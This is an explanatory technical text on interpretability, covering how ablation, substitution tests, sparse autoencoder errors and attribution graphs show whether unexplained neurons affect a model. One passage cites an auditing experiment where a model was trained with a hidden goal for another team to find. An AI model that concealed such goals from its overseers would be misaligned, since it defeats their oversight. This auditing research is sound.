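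Sums of features also have trouble with combinations, much as weighted sums do with "snow AND dog". In an example from *PolySAE* (2026), an autoencoder that represents "Starbucks" with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both stars and coffee. *PolySAE* adds terms that depend on pairs of features, so a combination can contribute something its parts don't.

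### When the concept is elsewhere in the layer

A layer may represent a concept that no single neuron matches. In the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, some neurons detect curves, but the set of detectors seemed to have gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps. A list of single-neuron formulas would have suggested that the network ignores those curves.

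A researcher can check for this by training probes for the concept on one neuron, on a few neurons, and on the whole layer, then testing them on new data. If only the larger probes succeed, the concept is present but spread across neurons. If even the whole-layer probe fails, the concept may be missing, or the layer may store it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. A successful probe shows only that the information is available. Probes for simple concepts may succeed even on a network with random weights, so the researcher should also train the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.

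Features can help explain the neuron itself too. Taking the autoencoder's equation for neuron $n$ alone gives

$$x_n \approx b_n + \sum_i f_i\,d_{i,n},$$

where $d_{i,n}$ is the weight of neuron $n$ in the direction of feature $i$. For neuron 1 in the example, this is cat − 2 × bus + lamp. It is a weighted sum like those of Oikarinen and Weng, except that its vocabulary comes from the layer instead of from a list of labels. It leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

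The number of large terms in this sum would help show why a formula search failed. If three or four features account for most of a neuron's activation, the concept list probably lacked words for them, and adding those labels could give the neuron a short formula. If it takes hundreds of features, the neuron probably has no short description in terms of them, however good the search.

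## How can one tell whether an unexplained neuron matters?

A neuron that nobody can describe may have a large effect on the network's answers, or almost none. The scores discussed so far mostly can't distinguish these cases, because they compare an explanation with the neuron's activations and leave out the network's output.

### Accuracy while a neuron fires

Mu and Andreas tried to link explanations to performance by correlating each neuron's IoU with the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activate that neuron. Accuracy rises with IoU in the image classifier (r = 0.31) and falls with it in the language network (r = −0.60). IoU therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy (r²) between image neurons and 36% between language neurons.

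Mu and Andreas trace the opposite signs to the concept lists. People labelled the images with objects and parts that help in recognising scenes, so a neuron that matches those labels is probably useful. Deciding whether one sentence entails another takes more than spotting a few words, so a rule short enough for the search to find is usually a shortcut. If they are right, a language neuron that short formulas do not explain may be more useful than one that fits them.

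The correlation of −0.60 is weaker evidence for this than it appears. In the language network, IoU also rises with how often a neuron fires, so neurons with high scores, such as neuron 473, do not always have simple rules. If accuracy also varies with firing rate, that alone could produce part of the correlation. Repeating the analysis with a score that adjusts for firing rate would show how much of the correlation remains.

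The correlations also don't show that a neuron causes the right or wrong answers. A neuron may fire on photographs that are easy to classify for other reasons, and the network might do equally well without it.

### From a neuron to an answer

Mu and Andreas also used their formulas to change the network's answers. Neuron 39 fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and its weights favour contradiction. The network correctly labels the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" as entailing the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network's answer changed to contradiction, although the right answer is neutral.

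Such edits show that a word matters to the network, but they affect many neurons at once. In the image classifier, the neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". Making the water blue changes the answer to "grotto", but it does so in many other networks too. The change may therefore come from a bias in the training data these networks share, which makes it weak evidence about this neuron.

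A more direct measure is available in the last hidden layer, where each neuron has one weight $w$ per answer. An activation of $a$ changes the log-odds of answer A over answer B by

$$a\,(w_A - w_B).$$

Mu and Andreas print the weights and a few strong activations, which is enough to compare neuron 473 with neuron 870.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for entailment | Weight for contradiction | Effect on the odds of contradiction over entailment |
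|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 (gender-sensitive) | 29.31 | −0.046 | 0.040 | multiplies them by 12 |
| 473 (unclear) | 31.62 | 0.020 | −0.050 | divides them by 9 |

On these sentence pairs, the neuron without a clear explanation has nearly as much influence as the one with a clear explanation. But the calculation compares each activation with zero. If neuron 473 had an activation of about 30 on almost every pair, a constant could replace it, because the activation would carry almost no information about the input. A more informative test would replace the activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input and measure how well the network performs.

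### Removing one neuron

Ablation answers this question by replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average, and measuring what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether neurons that favour one class matter more than others. They studied a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each neuron, they calculated

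$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured the change in the network's test loss. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading.

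Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average performance hides most of the damage. When they removed a neuron that fires for beds from an AlexNet that classifies scenes, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, and these two classes account for 38 of them. For over half of the neurons in the same layer, removing just that neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

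With only 200 test images per class, the worst of 365 classes will always show some loss of accuracy by chance. But the classes that lose the most accuracy when a neuron is removed match what the neuron fires for. For example, removing a neuron for waterfalls lowers the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points, and also lowers it on fountains and hot springs. The few classes that improve do so only slightly and are unrelated to what the neuron fires for.

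Zhou and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each neuron with the neuron's IoU for its best single concept. Removing neurons with a higher IoU tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but it does more damage to the class each neuron affects most. Class selectivity predicts the damage to that class better than IoU does. They suggest that neurons matching a concept contribute to many classes.

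### Removing several neurons

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea in a larger scene classifier, VGG-16. For every scene class, they used the training images to rank the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on that class, then ran their tests on separate images. The four most important neurons for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just these four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% on the task of telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

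| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes follow the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons lowers its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points. A neuron can be irrelevant to one class and essential to another, so anyone testing a neuron's importance has to specify what it might be important for.

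They then counted how many classes have each neuron among their top four. With 365 classes and 512 neurons, the average is about three classes per neuron. Neurons important to many classes have a higher IoU, while those important to one class or none tend to be harder to interpret. This is some of the most direct evidence on unexplained neurons, and it suggests that they matter less on average in this network. It is only a tendency, though, so any particular unexplained neuron could still matter.

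Groups of neurons that respond to similar things also have predictable effects. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes silencing all the face-selective neurons in an image network. The more strongly these neurons respond to a category, the more silencing them impairs recognition of that category (r = −0.61).

### Does a network need selective neurons?

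Ablation shows how removing a neuron affects a trained network, but not whether the network could have learned the task without neurons of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by training networks with an extra loss term that rewards or penalises class selectivity. Penalising it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on a small version of ImageNet by over two percentage points. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a two-point drop. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

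This result undermines the assumption that a neuron contributes little unless it responds mainly to one class. It doesn't show that networks could do without neurons that people can describe, because a neuron could have low class selectivity and still be described very well by a formula. A neuron that fires for trees, for example, would respond to forests, parks and gardens.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later. A neuron that seems unimportant in the finished network may therefore have mattered more while the network was learning.

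### Single neurons in language models

Studies of language models seem to disagree about how much single neurons matter. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a search for the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output by more than a chosen amount. Removing even a small set can cripple a model's language abilities. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes a similar search in models that process both images and text, which ranks neurons by their activation and by how sensitive the loss is to them. Removing the few top-ranked neurons makes the model produce meaningless text whatever the input.

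Removing a typical neuron, by contrast, can have an effect too small to detect. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed neurons from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured the change in loss on its written reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024. To find the smallest effect this set-up could detect, he also made a meaningless change about the size of a rounding error, which moved the loss by 0.0001, about four times the median effect.

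Mishra then ranked neurons by importance on each half of the data separately. If the measurements were reliable, the two rankings would agree.

| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Mishra also removed neurons in 50 groups of 100 and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The sum was always negative, which would mean that removing the neurons lowers the loss. Yet removing the whole group at once raised the loss in 90% of cases. He concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. But each individual effect is too small to measure, so a small systematic rounding error could produce the same pattern.

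The two sets of results are compatible, because a model with 250,880 neurons can have a few essential ones and many whose individual removal has little effect. A very small measured effect is therefore normal for an unexplained neuron in a language model. It is weak evidence that the neuron does nothing, because the neuron may still contribute as part of a group.

### Neurons known by their effect

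A search for what makes a neuron fire can fail even when the neuron's effect on the output is easy to describe. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* distinguishes input-based explanations, which describe the inputs that activate a neuron, from output-based explanations, which describe the neuron's effect on the output. Logical formulas are input-based, as are most published explanations.

A neuron in an image generator activates before the picture exists, so it can't be detecting anything in it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues matched such neurons with objects in the finished pictures, then removed the neurons. In a network that generates outdoor scenes with churches, removing 20 neurons matched with trees erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network also filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

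Some neurons in language models mainly control how confident the model is. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which make the model's predictions more or less spread out without changing its first choice much. Entropy measures this spread, and is low if one word gets nearly all the probability and high if many words share it.

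To see how such a neuron works, take the final steps of the model. For the next word, the model has a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, and each neuron in the last layer adds its activation $a$ times a fixed direction $\mathbf{w}$. A step called LayerNorm divides the result by its spread $\sigma$, and a matrix $W$ turns it into one score per word. Leaving out some details, the scores are

$$\frac{W(\mathbf{x} + a\mathbf{w})}{\sigma(\mathbf{x} + a\mathbf{w})}.$$

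For an entropy neuron, $W\mathbf{w}$ is close to zero, so the top of the fraction barely changes. But a large $a$ still increases the spread at the bottom, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor. For example, if two words have scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers that to 73%, but the first word is still the more likely one.

Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in GPT-2 Small by looking for large output weights that have little direct influence on the scores. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that still has them is probably useful in some other way. They then measured two effects of replacing a neuron's activation with its average, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The total effect is the average size of the change in loss. The direct effect is the same measurement with the LayerNorm spread frozen at its original value.

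For 100 random neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, sometimes only a small fraction of it. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because freezing one step removes most of these neurons' influence. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions that $W$ almost ignores, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

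One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly assigns a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduces the resulting loss. Averaging the signed changes in loss would hide part of this effect, because the small increases and large decreases partly cancel out. Measuring accuracy would also miss most of it, since the neuron rarely changes the model's top prediction.

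The neuron is especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues wrote 100-token passages twice in a row and capped the neuron's activation at its earlier average during the second copy. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less certain when text repeats. Disabling one of the attention heads that detect repetition also made the neuron much less active. So the neuron does have a trigger, a signal from elsewhere in the model, but a list of words and grammatical categories contains no concept for it.

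Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. The language model Pythia 410M on average predicts common words more often than they occur, so one of these neurons brings predictions closer to the overall frequencies by suppressing common words and promoting rare ones. These experiments show that examining a neuron's effect on the output can reveal its role even when its activations seem to follow no pattern. None of them included a formula search, so they don't show how poorly formulas would explain these neurons.

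### Putting the explanation in the neuron's place

A substitution test measures how much of a neuron's effect an explanation accounts for. It replaces the neuron's activation with the explanation's prediction and runs the rest of the network as usual. If the explanation captures what the network uses, the loss should hardly change.

A logical formula is only true or false, so it needs two numbers to predict an activation. A natural choice is the neuron's average activation where the formula is true and its average where the formula is false, both calculated on separate data. If the formula has nothing to do with the neuron, the two averages are equal and the prediction is always the neuron's overall average. An uninformative formula therefore does exactly as well as ablation to the average, which makes this kind of ablation the right baseline. The share of the effect that the formula recovers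 is

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{formula}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where each $L$ is the network's average loss. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact network | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| Loss with the neuron at its average | 2.540 | 2.501 |
| Loss with the formula's prediction | 2.512 | 2.501 |
| Effect of the neuron | 0.040 | 0.001 |
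| Share that the formula recovers | 70% | 0% |
| Effect still unexplained | 0.012 | 0.001 |

Neuron B is wholly unexplained but hardly matters on average, though it could still matter if its effect is concentrated on a few rare inputs. Neuron A has a fairly good explanation, yet its unexplained part has twelve times the effect of the whole of neuron B. A researcher with time to study only one should choose neuron A, but ranking them by IoU could easily lead to choosing neuron B.

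The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose that setting neuron A to zero raises the loss to 2.700 because later layers rely on its usual level. With that loss as the baseline, a formula that is true everywhere would recover 80% of the effect just by restoring the neuron's average activation, and the real formula would recover 94%.

The substitution test also captures differences that correlation misses. *NeuronScope* (2026), like the earlier work on GPT-2, scores natural-language explanations by correlation. Predictions that are all ten times too large can correlate perfectly with the neuron's real activations, but substituting them into the network could ruin its output. Correlation also treats all inputs alike, whether or not the network's answer depends on the neuron for a given input.

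As a rough guide, if the loss grows with the square of the error in the activation, at the same rate for every input, then the share recovered equals the share of variance that the explanation accounts for. The best weighted sums of concepts for a ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.38, would then recover about 14%. A result well above this estimate would suggest that the explanation is more accurate on the inputs where errors affect the loss most, and a result well below it would suggest that the explanation is less accurate on those inputs.

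### What happened when researchers tried it

Mu and Andreas left open whether their formulas could replace neurons. Testing this would take little computation for the layers they studied, because only the final classification step follows them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a substitution test with worded descriptions of features instead of formulas for neurons. They worked on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model:

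1. They trained a transcoder on the layer, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time.
2. A language model described each feature in a sentence, based on texts where the feature is active.
3. Llama 3 8B read each description together with a new text and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the feature should be on the last token.
4. They rescaled each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as its real activations.
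5. They kept the 32 strongest predictions, put them in place of the real activations, and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

With every feature replaced, the model did about as well as it had after seeing 10–15% of its training data, which is little better than when the layer's output is replaced with zeros. The transcoder caused part of this drop, since using it with its real activations already reduces the model's performance to what it was about 25% of the way through training. The descriptions made performance considerably worse, and without the rescaling in step 4 the model was barely better than an untrained one.

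False alarms were the main problem. Even if the predictions had correctly identified 99% of the inactive features, the other 1% would have produced about 320 false alarms per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The predictions actually identified around 80%, which corresponds to roughly 6,500 false alarms per token. The rescaling removed many of them but also silenced features that should have been active. A description can therefore sound right on the texts where its feature fires and still be useless as a replacement, because it also matches too many texts where the feature is inactive.

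When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the features, choosing those with the best interpretability scores hurt the model's performance less than choosing at random. The scores are therefore some evidence of whether an explanation can replace its feature, though good scores weren't enough to preserve performance.

Replacing a whole layer is much harder than replacing one neuron, because thousands of small errors add up. The result therefore doesn't rule out that some neurons have formulas that recover most of their effect. It does show why predictions have to account for uncertainty. If a neuron usually doesn't fire where its formula is true, the formula should predict only a slightly raised activation there, and the neuron's average activation over those places gives that prediction.

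### What can go wrong

Removing neurons one at a time can make redundant neurons seem irrelevant. Suppose two neurons carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both raises the loss by 0.1. The six neurons that make Llama continue "an" with a vowel seem to be redundant.

Some training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout switches off a random share $D$ of the neurons at each training step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate that a layer's code without redundancy would keep only a share $(1-D)^N$ of its capacity after $N$ layers, while an error-correcting code could keep $1-D$ throughout. With $D = 0.2$ and five layers, the code without redundancy would keep 33% of its capacity and the error-correcting code could keep 80%. Dropout therefore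 favors networks that spread information across neurons so that no single neuron is essential.

Later layers can compensate for a missing neuron. Freezing those layers at their original values, as Stolfo and colleagues did with LayerNorm, separates the neuron's direct effect, which is what it contributes when the network runs normally, from its total effect, which is how removing it changes the network's behavior. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, later layers have compensated for the loss.

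Ablating a neuron by fixing its activation can give it a value it never normally takes. If an activation is 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.1, which never occurs. Morcos and colleagues found that setting many neurons to their averages damaged their CIFAR-10 network more than setting them to zero. If the ablated network performs badly because the value is unnatural, almost any formula that replaces the neuron will seem to recover much of the lost performance.

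One remedy is to use real activations. For the baseline, the researcher copies the neuron's activation from another random input. To test the explanation, the researcher copies it from a random input on which the formula has the same truth value as on the original input. Each activation is then realistic by itself but may not fit with those of the other neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such unfamiliar internal states among the main risks of copying activations between inputs, along with duplicate mechanisms, correlated variables and overly narrow datasets. It also notes that the share recovered can be below 0 or above 100%. A negative share means the explanation does more harm than the baseline.

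A neuron can seem irrelevant if it is tested on the wrong tokens. Mishra demonstrates this problem with attention heads, which are larger components that pass information between tokens. Reasoning models usually state their answer before the end of their written reasoning, so they can repeat it at the end with almost no risk of error. Mishra shows that the loss on those final tokens is close to zero and barely changes when a component is removed. When he used this loss to decide which heads to delete from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, their accuracy ended up 28 and 32 points lower than when he used the loss on the reasoning itself.

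### Testing one neuron, step by step

The same steps work for a direction that combines several neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that replacing one neuron's activation is a special case of replacing the activation along a direction.

1. **Choose the data and the measure.** Use inputs like the ones the network will handle in practice. Record the loss, the accuracy for each class, and for language models the entropy of the predictions. Split the data into one part for finding explanations and another for testing them.
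2. **Measure the neuron's total effect.** Replace its activation with its average, then with activations from random other inputs. Record the average change in loss both with its sign and without it, and list the classes and inputs that change most.
3. **Compare the effect with the measurement error.** Make a change the size of a rounding error and see how far the loss moves. Check that the neuron's effect is similar on two halves of the test data, and see where it ranks among other neurons in the layer.
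4. **If the effect is too small to measure, test groups.** Remove the neuron together with others whose activations or output weights are similar, then remove the same group without it. If the neuron still makes no difference, record it as unexplained and without a measurable effect on this data, and stop here.
5. **Substitute the explanation.** Find the best formula, phrase or weighted sum on the first part of the data, use it to predict the activation on the second part, and calculate the share recovered and the effect that remains. Repeat this with another neuron's explanation, refitting the predicted values, to see how much a wrong explanation recovers.
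6. **Inspect what the explanation misses.** *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* describes how to collect the inputs on which a neuron fires but part of its formula doesn't hold, and the same can be done with the whole formula. Add the inputs on which the formula is true but the neuron is off, and sort both groups by how much the substitution changes the loss. The costliest errors then come first, even if the activations are modest.
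7. **Revise and test again.** If the costly errors have something in common, add a concept for it and repeat step 5 on data that played no part in finding it.
8. **If no trigger emerges, start from the output.** Check which answers the neuron's weights favour, and whether removing it changes the first choice, the confidence or the balance between common and rare words. Freeze later steps one at a time to find out which of them carry the effect.
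9. **Report the size of the effect with the share explained.** For neuron A, that would be "an effect of 0.040, of which the formula recovers 70%", together with the dataset, the baseline and the measurement error.

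## What can be claimed about a model that is partly unexplained?

However carefully researchers test a model's neurons, their explanations will leave some of its behaviour unpredicted. How much this matters depends on the claim someone wants to make.

| Claim | Example | What would support it | How the remainder could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | This layer has information about gender | One neuron or direction that tracks gender on new data | Hardly at all |
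| Absence | This layer has no information about gender | A failed search, using a method that usually finds such concepts | It could contain the concept |
| Completeness | Nothing except these neurons affects the answer | Answers that stay the same when everything else changes, on every relevant input | It could change the answer |

A claim that a model contains certain information needs only one good example. The formula for neuron 870 is evidence that the language network has some information about gender, even if nobody can explain the other neurons in the layer. The formula doesn't show that this information causes the network's answers, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

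A claim that a concept is absent from a model has to hold for every neuron and every combination of neurons. Mu and Andreas are especially worried about people who use formulas to look for bias, because the search can't return a concept that the dataset doesn't label. If their concept list had left out "man" and "woman", the search would have given neuron 870 some other formula, and a reader might have concluded that the network ignores gender.

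A failed search is still some evidence of absence. If the concept has a prior probability $\pi$ of being present, and the method finds a share $d$ of the concepts that are present, then after a failed search the probability is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

A failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 44% if the method finds 20% of such concepts, and to 5% if it finds 95%. Researchers can estimate this rate, $d$, by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and another tried to discover it. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so the estimate could be too high.

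Completeness is even harder to claim, because a complete explanation must also cover inputs that nobody has tried. In Mu and Andreas's image classifier, a neuron that contributes to the answer "clean room" also fires for ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Someone who had studied the neuron only on ordinary photographs of rooms could have described it accurately without suspecting that an igloo would have this effect.

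### Why averages hide rare failures

Suppose an explanation misses a behaviour that occurs on 1 input in 100,000 and adds 5 to the loss there. Because the loss is $-\ln p$, adding 5 to it divides the probability of the right answer by about 148. An answer with a probability of 90% drops to 0.6%. But the average loss rises by only

$$\frac{5}{100{,}000} = 0.00005,$$

which is half of what Mishra measured after a change the size of a rounding error.

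The test data may not contain the behaviour. A random sample of 25,600 inputs, the number of tokens that Stolfo and colleagues used to measure the effects of single neurons, has a 77% chance of missing it. A sample would have to contain about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. But the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day, and anyone who discovered the trigger could produce it at will.

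A test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If a million random inputs produce no failures, the rate is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way. For rare or deliberately chosen inputs, researchers would have to search for cases where the explanation fails badly and report the largest errors they find along with the average.

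### How much do sparse autoencoders leave out?

Most measurements of how much of a whole layer is unexplained come from sparse autoencoders, which approximate the layer's activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers usually report the share of variance that this reconstruction explains, or the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The second measure is a substitution test for the whole layer.

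These measures can disagree. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, and notes that variance explained doesn't capture how errors affect later layers. *ReSAE* (2026) trains autoencoders on what remains of a layer's activations after removing a linearly predictable part. They explain less variance than ordinary autoencoders, but the model performs better when their reconstructions replace several layers at once.

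Even measures of reconstruction alone can give very different impressions of the same layer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that all its replacement layers have errors averaging less than 30% of the length of the real output, and explain more than 60% of its variance. A layer can have a 30% error and still leave 40% of the variance unexplained, because length includes the layer's average output, while variance measures only how the output differs between inputs.

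*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how misleading a good score can be. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In these layers, a few activations are enormous and can be mostly the same regardless of the text, so one direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

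If $w$ is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the total share left unexplained is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{other}},$$

where $U_{\text{dominant}}$ and $U_{\text{other}}$ are the unexplained shares along that direction and outside it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. The autoencoder leaves 33% of that part unexplained, but this is only 0.04% of the total, so the reported score is 99.96%. Across the models tested, the autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

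To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This lowers the error outside that direction by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% to about 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. So the dominant direction explains why the scores looked so good, but it isn't the main cause of the error outside it.

The same problem affects rankings of the most important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one, then retrained the autoencoders from a different random start. Across five models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in the new run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The autoencoder can build the dominant direction from several features whose other parts cancel out, and this combination differs between runs. Removing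 one of these features disturbs the cancellation and raises the loss, so its high rank partly reflects how the autoencoder happened to divide up the activations. With the dominant direction removed before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred.

### Is the error just noise?

If the error were random noise, a model might not need it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it follows a pattern. They studied 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and borrowed the astronomers' term "dark matter" for what the autoencoders miss. Their analysis splits each error in two:

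1. Subtract the reconstruction from the real activations $\mathbf{x}$ to get the error $\mathbf{e}$.
2. Find the matrix $B$ for which $B\mathbf{x}$, plus a constant, best predicts $\mathbf{e}$, using 150,000 sets of activations.
3. Test the prediction on another 97,000 sets. The predicted part is the linear error, and what remains is the nonlinear error.

The linear part of the error typically accounts for about half of its variance, though the share ranges from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. A weighted sum of the activations predicts the error's size even better, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length in most layers.

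An error can be predictable without being explained. An autoencoder with no features would have an error equal to the activations minus a constant, which a matrix could predict perfectly. This would show that the autoencoder had missed something without identifying what. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the result is an average over coordinates, so it doesn't mean that most of the error is predictable in every case.

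Larger autoencoders reduce the linear error, which suggests that it contains features the autoencoders haven't learned yet. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear error stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, if the number of active features stays the same. In some other layers it seems to fall a little. Engels and colleagues also tried a better method for choosing which features to activate. It reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

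The researchers suspect that the nonlinear error differs in kind from the linear error, but their direct comparison found only modest differences. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. The features learned from the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the nonlinear error does affect the model's output, even if nobody can say what it represents.

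The errors also tend to be large on the same tokens, whatever the size of the autoencoder, so the features may describe particular kinds of text badly even when the average error is small.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model reaches one answer on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, builds such graphs from a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for parts of the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the errors enter the graph:

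1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record each layer's output and the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.
2. Replace each layer with its transcoder, and add an error node equal to the difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Keep the attention patterns fixed, and calculate how much each feature, input word and error node contributes to later features and to the answer.
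4. Remove features and connections with little influence, so that people can read the graph.

With the error nodes included, the replacement model gives exactly the same answer as the original on this prompt, however bad the transcoders are. If a transcoder always predicted zero, its error node would contain the layer's whole output.

The error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show what produced them. A small error at each step can therefore leave much of the answer untraced. Suppose, for simplicity, that all contributions are positive and error nodes supply 10% of the input to every feature along a path. After five steps, only

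$$0.9^5 = 0.59$$

of the effect can be followed back to the words in the prompt.

Testing without the error nodes is more informative because the output can then differ from the original model's, so agreement counts as evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders in which removing the errors for the residual stream, the running total that layers read from and add to, severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and the other layers did less damage. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which proposes a way to certify autoencoders, also passes the reconstruction through the rest of the model without an error term.

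An attribution graph can still support a claim that a mechanism is present, especially if changing a feature in the original model changes the answer as the graph predicts. But a graph for one prompt doesn't cover other prompts, and because it holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. The graph also can't show that nothing else affects the answer.

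### Guarantees for small networks

Logical solvers can prove a limited kind of completeness. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, look for a formula $\varphi$ that guarantees a network's answer $c$:

$$\text{for every possible input } x,\quad \varphi(x) \Rightarrow \text{the network answers } c.$$

The formula describes input values, such as pixel brightness, rather than human concepts. The guarantee holds even though part of the model is unexplained, because the proof uses the network's actual weights and covers every input that satisfies the formula, including inputs that appear in no dataset.

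The method starts from one input and the network's answer to it. It writes the network as a set of equations and adds the false claim that this input gets a different answer, which lets a solver prove a contradiction. The method then uses the proof to find a looser condition on the input that still leads to the contradiction. Every input that meets this condition must get the same answer as the original input.

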